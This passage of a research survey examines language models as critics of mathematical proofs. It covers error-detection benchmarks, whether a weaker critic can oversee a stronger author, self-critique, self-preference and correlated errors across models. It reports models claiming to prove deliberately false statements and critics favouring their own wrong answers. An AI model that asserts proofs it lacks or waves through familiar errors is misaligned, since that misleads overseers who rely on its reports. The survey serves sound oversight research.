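The difference between the methods is about three errors out of 24, so it could easily be due to chance. Repeating the ordinary reading turned up almost no additional errors, which suggests that GPT-5.5 misses the same ones each time, but repeating the checks of the blocks raised the share found from 66% to 71%. Even with the better method, one of the strongest models of mid-2026 missed more than a quarter of the errors that specialists had reported. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and matched objections to it, so the scores depend partly on how accurately it did both.

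### Proofs of false statements

A model may also fail to notice that the statement it is trying to prove is false. BrokenArXiv, a test on the MathArena platform, measures how often this happens. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that the MathArena team took results from the abstracts of recent papers, altered them to be false, for example by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove the altered statements. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof.

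The table sets the results beside the same models' scores on the 2026 USAMO.

| Model | USAMO 2026 score | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 earned 95% of the marks on the olympiad, yet claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. The labels behind the 62% figure are more reliable than most verdicts on proofs, because the grading model only had to recognise whether an answer offered a proof, not whether the proof was valid.

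BrokenArXiv tests models as proof writers, so it is weaker evidence of how they would perform as critics. Because the prompt instructs the model to produce a proof, some failures may come from willingness to comply rather than inability to see that the statement is false. A critic has no such instruction. But every failure produces a proof that must contain an error, which a critic would then need to find.

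One question in the second round of First Proof asked whether a structure with certain properties exists. It does, but a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a proof that it does not. Most of the proof verified a hypothesis that the system had added unnecessarily. A critic could have confirmed many lines of that verification without learning that the conclusion was false.

### Checking at scale

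Author models have improved quickly since then. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported a third round in which GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that combines GPT-6 Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888. The harness both calls its models more often and checks their work, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from critique.

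The organisers deducted marks for wrong proofs in this round to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered when they had no sound proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, points out that the score therefore reflects the burden of reading a wrong proof. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered. The system built on Kimi K3, an open model, made major errors in every proof it submitted, and any checks it ran did not stop it from submitting those proofs.

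OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in the same month, which placed that burden on mathematicians in general. The three that the company withdrew the next day all failed because of one sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A critic that judged those two separately and accepted the construction might have found nothing wrong with them.

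Reports of the withdrawal do not identify who found the error, so the case does not show whether a model critic would have caught it. Any checks OpenAI made before publication missed it. A wrong sign is a local mistake that a critic can in principle find by redoing one calculation, but the faults that the First Proof referees described are harder to see.

The number of withdrawals is also a poor estimate of how many manuscripts were flawed, since nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. They also report that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, so the remaining 216 or so depend on someone reading the argument. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in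 the Lean proofs matched the original problems.

To estimate roughly how much a critic could help with a release of this size, suppose that 70 of 700 proofs are flawed and that critics perform as they did on AdvancedMathBench, counting only their verdicts.

| Critic | Proofs flagged | Valid proofs among them | Flawed proofs passed | Share of passed proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 184 | 133 | 19 | 3.6% |
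| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 23 | 43 | 6.7% |

With GPT-5.5 as the critic, experts would read 184 proofs, most of them valid, to find 51 of the 70 flawed ones. With Claude Opus 4.8 they would read only 49, but the critic would miss most of the flawed proofs. These figures assume a 10% error rate. A critic might do better on ordinary proofs, because those in AdvancedMathBench are unusually hard to judge for their level. It might do worse on research manuscripts, which are longer and more specialised than exam proofs.

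## Whether a critic must be able to solve the problem

If a critic could judge solutions only to problems it can solve itself, a weaker model could not supervise a stronger one on problems that only the stronger one can solve. Critics often re-solve a problem before judging a solution, but that doesn't show that they have to. The usual reason for optimism is that checking a solution tends to be easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, where the solver has to try many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid.

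### The argument that checking is easier

The argument has three premises:

1. A written solution is a certificate, meaning that it contains everything a reader needs to confirm the result.
2. Checking a certificate takes less work than finding one.
3. Language models can take advantage of this difference.

The first two premises come from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A network of 20 points has up to 6 × 10¹⁶ such routes, but checking a proposed route requires looking up only 20 connections. Most experts believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

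In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued that a model might find flaws in its own work because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This was their reply to the possible objection that a model that understood its mistakes would not have made them.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to chains of deductions. The solver has to find a chain that leads from the premises to the conclusion, while the checker only has to test each step of a given chain. If a ten-step proof has five plausible moves at each step, there are almost 10 million chains to search but only ten steps to check.

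The comparison with NP can't show that mathematical proofs are easy to check, because NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions. It also covers only the computational gap between finding a solution and checking it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this from a factual gap, the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A critic of proofs may benefit from both, since it can recognise that a theorem applies without having thought of using it.

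A model can learn to check solutions that it cannot find if each solution contains everything needed to verify it. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to tell correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones. On new graphs, it ranked the correct cycle above the incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but it could not generate a single correct cycle.

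They also proved that this can happen in general. Their model scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities of answer y to problem x before and after training, and β is a constant. Every correct answer can outscore every wrong one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ = β and the model answers correctly once in a billion attempts before training, it can become a perfect checker while still answering correctly fewer than three times in a billion.

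### Gaps in written proofs

Unlike a proof in Lean, which contains everything needed to check it, a proof in prose leaves out steps that the reader has to supply. Suppose a solver is asked for the largest value of xy + yz + zx, where x, y and z are positive numbers that add up to 3. The solver argues that the maximum must be at x = y = z = 1 because the expression is symmetric in the three variables, and gives the answer 3.

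The answer is right, but symmetry does not justify it. The expression x² + y² + z² is also symmetric, yet it has its minimum at the same point. A critic that finds this counterexample can reject the reasoning without solving the problem. To find out whether the answer is right, it has to solve the problem by proving that xy + yz + zx never exceeds 3.

Most gaps are smaller. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem (if α is irrational, the fractional parts of α, 2α, 3α and so on spread evenly between 0 and 1). The annotators objected that the solution did not specify the estimate it needed or the choice of n. To check whether the step can work, a critic has to find a suitable n and derive the estimate, which amounts to proving a lemma.

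A critic that cannot prove a lemma missing from a proof has to follow a general policy on gaps. It can object to every gap, and so reject valid proofs that omit routine steps, or it can trust every gap and pass flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 leans towards objecting on university-level proofs.

### Refuting a proof and certifying it

One error is enough to refute a proof, while certifying it means checking every step, so refutation is the easier task once somebody has found the error. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on self-critique, points out that confirming a reported bug takes much less work than finding it. Saunders and colleagues saw this with summaries that people had written to contain a hidden flaw. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques.

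The critic, however, has to find the error first, and that can be harder than solving the problem. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gave models 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked for an input on which each program fails. OpenAI's o3-mini could solve about 48.7% of the problems from scratch, judging by its contest rating. It found a failing input for 8.9% of the programs when given worked examples, and for 9.3% when also given a correct program to compare with.

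Knowing the solution therefore helped very little. The test was deliberately hard, since Sinha and colleagues favoured programs that had passed many of the contest's tests and removed those that random inputs could break. They also required a working counterexample, whereas a critic of proofs can point to an unjustified line. But the result shows that being able to solve a problem is not always enough to find a subtle error.

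How much easier it is to check work than to do it also depends on the kind of work. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Recovering a file from its hash is extremely hard, but checking the recovered file is easy. The obvious way to check a hash, however, is to calculate it again. A critic may likewise have to repeat all the work to check a long calculation in a mathematical proof.

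### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

To see whether models gain from easier checking, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing capability. Each learned to write short summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write critiques. They then compared three abilities:

- **Generating:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating:** the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it judges less likely to be flawed.
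- **Critiquing:** the quality when the model criticises both answers, a person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique is kept.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it could always recognise the better of two independent answers, it would be right 84% of the time, because it would fail only when both were wrong (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The gap between generating and discriminating would be 24 points. If it picked at random, the gap would be zero.

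Models did better by discriminating between answers or critiquing them than by generating them, both on summaries and on four artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers. The exceptions were tasks that a model could not do at all. These exceptions do not prove that a critic must be able to solve the problem, because even a good critic cannot get a right answer by choosing between two wrong ones.

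On summaries and logic puzzles, discriminating worked better than critiquing, so the models could apparently tell that some answers were poor but not explain why. For summaries, this gap did not shrink as the models became more capable. On addition and reading comprehension, critiquing worked better, partly because a program with the right answers helped by checking whether each critique was valid. The critics in AdvancedMathBench showed a similar gap between their verdicts and the reasons they gave.

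Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85% of the summaries by the weakest models and in fewer than 70% of those by the best. Critiquing improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. The trend was also less clear on the artificial tasks. The improvement depends on the critic growing along with the author, because a critic that stays the same faces a harder task as the author improves.

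More recent evidence shows that models do not fully use what they know when they judge answers. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the better of two answers. Models that solved more problems also judged better on average, but models still chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve, where guessing would be wrong on 50%. With the correct answer in the prompt, all the models chose correctly about 95% of the time. That result is weak evidence about checking proofs, because a model given the correct answer can often choose without reading the reasoning.

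### Judging solutions to problems the critic failed to solve

Claude Sonnet 4's results on Hard2Verify show that a model can judge solutions to problems it fails to solve. Only 4 of its own 72 solutions were fully correct. Its published scores as a critic imply that it accepted 41 of the benchmark's 42 correct solutions and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones. Most of these judgments were on problems where its own attempt had failed.

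The model succeeded mostly at judging whether a solution was correct. When asked for the first error, it named the right step in about 41 of the 158 flawed solutions, far fewer than GPT-5 did. The model had also written many of the flawed solutions itself, and its errors were the easiest to catch.

Pandit and colleagues compared solving and checking by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps of their own solutions. For each solution, the solving rate is the share of steps that the annotators marked correct, and the checking rate is the share of steps on which the critic agreed with the annotators. The checking rate was almost always higher, and the researchers concluded that critics may not need to be as powerful as the models they judge.

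This comparison is a weak test. A critic that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on all the correct ones, so its checking rate already equals the solving rate. If s is the solving rate, then:

checking rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

In the whole benchmark, 58% of steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps but rejected only 10.1% of the wrong ones. This gives it a checking rate of 61%, which would still be enough to pass the test.

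Plain accuracy can overstate a critic's ability when most answers are wrong. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a series of OpenAI and other models answer 500 very hard questions and judge one another's answers. Judging accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy as the models became more capable. But if the answering model is right 10% of the time, a critic that rejects every answer is 90% accurate. The stronger critics' higher accuracy may therefore have come partly from rejecting more answers rather than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

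Across the critics tested on Hard2Verify, however, Pandit and colleagues observed that those that accept almost everything tend to be poor at solving hard problems. They suggested that some basic solving ability may be necessary for checking.

### How far prompts can improve small critics

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* provides the best evidence that a critic need not be a frontier model. The small open models it tested came within about 11 points of the frontier models in balanced accuracy on olympiad proofs. But when each critic judged the same proof three times, the small models gave three identical verdicts up to 25 percentage points less often.

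The researchers then asked whether gpt-oss-120B was unable to detect the errors it missed or only needed better instructions. They took 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and a marking scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then repeatedly revised a set of prompts to help gpt-oss-120B find those errors.

The result was twelve prompts. With at least one of them, gpt-oss-120B found the error in 137 of the 140 proofs; with only the strictest, it found 108. The smaller gpt-oss-20B also flagged 137 errors with the same prompts, and Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90, although about 15% of the errors they flagged did not match the descriptions.

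These figures show that the errors were within the model's reach, but they overstate how well it would do as a critic:

- The researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 error descriptions by hand, and gpt-oss-120B itself decided whether its critiques matched them.
- The search used the same 140 proofs on which it measured success.
- A proof counted as caught if any of the twelve prompts found the error, but a supervisor would not know which prompt to believe.
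- Individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If twelve prompts each rejected only 10%, independently of one another, 72% of correct proofs would get at least one objection.

To make a usable critic, the researchers ran a second search for a combination of prompts that also accepts correct proofs. The resulting combination runs one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, in some cases to the level of the frontier models. Repeating a single prompt twelve times worked less well.

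Models with equal balanced accuracy can still differ in how often they accept flawed proofs, which matters for oversight. On the IMO-GradingBench proofs, gpt-oss-120B with the combined prompts accepted 14% of flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. The small model offset this by rejecting fewer correct proofs than GPT-5.2.

The study also did not measure whether the critics could solve the problems. It shows that a smaller model can be a good critic, but not that a model without the relevant mathematical ability can be. One of the twelve prompts even depends on that ability, because the critic has to try to repair the proof, which takes some problem-solving. The critic must reject the proof if a repair is necessary, so a critic that would otherwise fill a gap silently has to report it.

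### Proof-writing and error-finding

Kong and colleagues measured both abilities on their 31 doctoral-level problems. The table ranks six of the eleven model settings by proof-writing ability. As before, a rejection counts only if the critic's reasons were sound.

| Model | Valid proofs when writing | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 as a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 62.1% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
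| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid ones. Across all eleven settings, the rank correlation between proof-writing and rejecting invalid proofs was 0.784, where 1 means that the two rankings of the models are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. However, the better proof writers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (a correlation of −0.492), and the correlation between proof-writing and balanced F1 was only 0.214. Kong and colleagues conclude that skill at writing proofs does not reliably predict overall skill at judging them.

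With eleven settings, two of them versions of GPT-5.5, only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The weak link with balanced F1 may also be specific to this small set of problems. In Kong and colleagues' published scores for the full benchmark, performance at writing undergraduate proofs has a rank correlation of about 0.60 with balanced F1 as a critic and about 0.65 with rejecting invalid proofs. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks second at writing undergraduate proofs but ninth as a critic.

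The negative correlation between proof-writing scores and acceptance of valid proofs suggests that some of the better writers are also stricter, which would raise their rejection rates even if their judgment were no better. Requiring sound reasons limits this effect but does not remove it, because a critic that raises many objections is more likely to identify the real error. The proof-writing scores are also uncertain because they come from an automatic checker that, in a test on 94 proofs, accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones.

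Even so, the correlation of 0.784 suggests that finding errors requires some solving ability. But a critic doesn't need to be able to solve the whole problem. gpt-oss-120b wrote a valid proof in only about one attempt in eighteen, yet it rejected about a third of the invalid proofs for sound reasons while accepting 95.9% of the valid ones. The one-third figure may be somewhat high, because gpt-oss-120b also graded the critics' reasons, including its own.

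### Which part of critique depends on solving ability

A critic can check several things without knowing how to solve the problem. It can redo a calculation, notice that a proof omits a case, compare the statement proved with the statement asked for, and check whether a cited theorem's conditions hold. These checks require only the written solution or a reference, and they can be enough to reject a proof.

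A critic's ability to solve problems matters most when the proof leaves something out. The only sure way to decide whether the missing argument exists is to find that argument or a counterexample. The critic therefore needs to be able to prove the missing lemma, which is usually easier than the original problem but takes the same kind of skill. The referees of research-level proofs often found that a proof omitted its hardest step, and the lemma may then be nearly as hard as the original problem.

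This would explain why proof-writing skill correlates with rejecting invalid proofs but not with accepting valid ones. A lenient critic accepts valid proofs whether or not it could fill their gaps, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that it has verified them. To reject proofs with gaps that can't be filled while accepting those that omit routine steps, a critic has to distinguish the two kinds of omission. One could test this explanation by asking critics to prove the omitted lemmas separately and comparing the results with their verdicts on the full proofs.

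## Models judging their own work and that of similar models

A model reviewing its own solution is the clearest case of a critic exactly as capable as the author model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to solve a problem, look for mistakes in the answer, and answer again using their own review. The researchers did not tell the models whether the first answer was right. Accuracy on GSM8K fell after the review.

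| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the researchers used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one.

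The test put strong models at a disadvantage because they had few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. GPT-4 had only 9 wrong answers out of 200, so if it had repaired them all but spoiled 5% of its right ones, its score would still have fallen slightly. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt simply asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, the model scored 91.0% after one review and again after two, only half a point below its first answers.

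Debate between copies of one model helped less than voting. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers over two rounds reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over the same number of independent answers reached 88.2%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this research, reports that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback and when it has been fine-tuned on a large amount of data.

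### What reasoning models changed

Developers have since trained reasoning models that check their work while they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of the outputs by Qwen3 models, 73% of those by models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output), and only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases show that a model tried to check something, but not that the check worked.

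A separate review by the same model added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already done most of the checking they could do. Any errors left in a finished solution have already got past the model's own checks, so the same model will probably miss many of them again. A model can be good at correcting itself and still gain little from reviewing its finished work.

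### Three ways to miss a familiar error

Two equally capable people can correct each other because they know different things. A model and its copy know the same things, and two models trained on similar data may come close. At least three effects could make such a critic miss errors:

- **Shared ignorance.** The critic has the same false belief as the author model, or lacks the same fact, and would accept the error from anyone.
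- **Preference for its own style.** The critic rates a solution more highly because it resembles the critic's own writing.
- **Being led along.** The critic would reject the false step if asked about it separately, but follows the solution's reasoning and repeats the mistake.

GPT-4o's false statement probably misled Qwen2.5-72B on the problem about two primes. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the statement even though it had solved the problem correctly while judging another solution.

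An experiment could distinguish the three effects by giving the author model its own flawed solution in different forms. The table shows what the model would do if only one effect were present.

| What the critic judges | Shared ignorance | Preference for its own style | Being led along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own flawed solution | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The same argument, rewritten by another model | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
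| The faulty step alone, posed as a question | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

In practice the effects would combine, so the researchers would compare acceptance rates over many solutions. They would also need correct solutions in the same three forms, in case one form makes the critic stricter whether or not the solution is correct. An expert would have to confirm that the rewritten solutions still contained the error. Existing studies cover parts of this design.

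### How much is preference for its own answers

Most of models' preference for their own answers in mathematics is justified because those answers are right, but models also favour their own answers when they are wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked eleven models to choose between their own answer and another model's, and looked at the MATH-500 problems on which exactly one of the two was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Models did this less when they reasoned for longer before choosing.

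The 86% may not reflect a bias toward the critic's own work, because a critic that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the alternatives. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the critic's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. Any preference that remains after the swap cannot be preference for the critic's own work.

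The study measured the probability that a critic votes for the wrong answer. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 28.3% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 30.4%, so it showed no favouritism. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probabilities were 54.1% for its own and 34.1% for the others'. That 20-point difference is too large to be chance alone, but it comes from only 20 problems. Of the eleven critics, only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B clearly preferred their own wrong answers. Across all nine datasets, which also include code, translation and summaries, the swap accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

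The findings were similar, though less certain, when Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the critic. That comparison is close to the second row of the table above. It separates style from the other two effects, but not shared ignorance from being led along, because either of those would make a critic accept the error from any author.

### How much is being led along

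Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removed ignorance and style as explanations by keeping the text of the error fixed. He put the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the right answer. He then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error / success after the user's error)

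For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without long reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. On GSM8K problems, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of errors planted in its own reply and 88.9% of those planted in the user's message. On a harder set, built from errors that language models had made themselves, the figures were 65.6% and 62.5%. This is some of the best evidence that a model can treat its own work as critically as anyone else's.

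Planted errors are not necessarily typical, however. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a fresh session, so that the model reads it as outside text. Going by Tsui's figures, this would catch only a small share of the missed errors. The model may miss the rest because it still lacks the knowledge to spot them, or because the reasoning misleads it even when presented as someone else's.

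### Self-critique of long reasoning

DeltaBench, released in February 2025, tests critics on the long reasoning that models write before they answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 such traces by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 562 of them on mathematics and the rest on programming, science and general reasoning. Each trace is divided into sections, 16 on average, and people with graduate training labelled each one. A critic has to list every section that contains an error, and its score is the ordinary F1 for identifying those sections, averaged over the traces.

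Every critic scored low. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with 40.8, and DeepSeek-R1 got 28.4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of the other two models. QwQ and Gemini also scored lower on their own traces.

DeepSeek-R1's gap may be partly due to the kinds of errors it had to find. Most critics spot calculation errors more easily than other kinds, and these made up 3.1% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's traces, compared with 17.9% in QwQ's. A critic unrelated to any of the three models might therefore also do worse on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

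Difficulty alone cannot explain all three gaps, though. Suppose a score depended only on the critic's skill and on how hard each author's errors were to find, and each critic judged the other two authors equally often. For all three models to do worse on their own traces, each author's errors would have to be harder to find than the average of the other two's, which is impossible. Unless the gaps arose by chance, at least one model must have had a particular weakness in judging its own work.

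Not all models are lenient towards their own work. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was lenient towards its own steps, but GPT-5 caught its own errors more often than it caught Gemini's. Seven of the eleven critics that Roytburg and colleagues tested on MATH-500 were slightly less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for another model's. How well a model criticises itself seems to depend on the model and the kind of errors it makes, so results for one model do not reliably predict results for another.

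### An internal direction linked to error detection

A critic may also detect an error without reporting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models, three distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one from the Qwen3 family. On GSM8K problems, the three distilled models explicitly corrected the slip less than 6% of the time. They can certainly add 3 and 4, so they were clearly following the inserted error. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong result but their final answer was right.

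The researchers looked for the source of this recovery in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For 1,000 problems, they compared final answers that followed corrupted reasoning with final answers that followed sound reasoning. All the answers were correct. The difference between the average activations gives a direction, v, which the researchers could add to the model's activations while it worked:

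new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less so. On ProcessBench, setting α to 1 improved error detection by about 5% in all four models, and negative values reduced it. On a set of flawed solutions to logic and arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 52% to 56%. Changing v therefore changes how many errors a model reports, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and detection would be.

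But the direction may partly control how strict the critic is. With a positive α, Qwen3-4B also accepted somewhat fewer correct solutions. The combined F1 score rose, but making a lenient critic stricter can raise F1 even if the critic gets no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The results also don't show that models detect their own errors without reporting them. Judging by the published rates, when the four models made errors in their own reasoning on GSM8K, they still reached the right final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. Models may detect a crude error that someone else inserted but miss one that follows from their own understanding of the problem.

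The evidence for harder mathematics is weak. With a positive α, each model solved between zero and two more problems out of 30 on each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with numerical answers. Phan and colleagues suggest that the direction captures arithmetic checking, whereas errors on AIME problems come from missing knowledge. ProcessBench contains olympiad problems, but the 5% improvement is an overall figure. None of these tests required a model to find a missing lemma or a misapplied theorem in a full proof.

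### Different models, similar mistakes

If a model cannot reliably check its own work, using another model of similar strength helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

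*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between two models with a score like Cohen's kappa. Unlike kappa, the score calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies, since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right.

If two models each answered 80% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.42. The published version of this measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of their single choices.

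Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the right answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After correcting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

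Shared errors could produce the same correlation without any bias towards a familiar style. A critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the solution will approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even when they come from different developers. If that continues, it will be harder to find an independent critic for the strongest models. However, errors in the answer keys may account for some of the trend. If 1% of the keys are wrong and two models make independent mistakes, two models that each answer 95% of four-option questions correctly will give the same answer to about 81% of the questions on which both are marked wrong, mostly because both gave the correct answer. For two models that are right 60% of the time, the figure is about 34%.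 The comparison also used only multiple-choice questions, and two models that choose the same wrong option may still find different gaps in a proof.

### Checking across model families

Lu and colleagues measured directly how much a critic from another family helps. They tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks, including school and competition mathematics, and calculated each critic's gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

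Suppose an author model is right 60% of the time and a critic accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the critic also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 9 percentage points.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training for reasoning widened the difference, making Qwen models less useful as critics of their own work and more useful as critics of other families' work.

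These averages reflect the solvers' strength as well as their families. When a strong critic judges its own solutions, the solver is also strong, while solvers from other families are weaker on average and make errors that are easier to catch. A fairer test would compare a critic's results on its own solutions with its results on those of an equally strong model from another family. Lu and colleagues did find that when the critic and solver came from different families, gains fell as their solutions became more similar. That supports choosing a critic that reasons differently, although similarity may itself be related to strength.

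### What a second critic adds

Suppose two critics each miss 30% of flawed proofs, and a supervisor rejects a proof if either critic objects. A flawed proof gets through only if both miss the flaw. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of flawed proofs get through. If they miss exactly the same proofs, 30% get through, the same as with one critic.

| Share of the first critic's misses that the second also misses | Flawed proofs that pass both |
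|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 9% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 100% (identical) | 30% |

A weaker critic can be a better second reader than an equally strong one if its misses overlap less with the first critic's. If the first critic misses 30% of flawed proofs, adding a second that independently misses 40% leaves 12% undetected. Adding one that is as strong as the first but repeats 70% of its misses leaves 21%.

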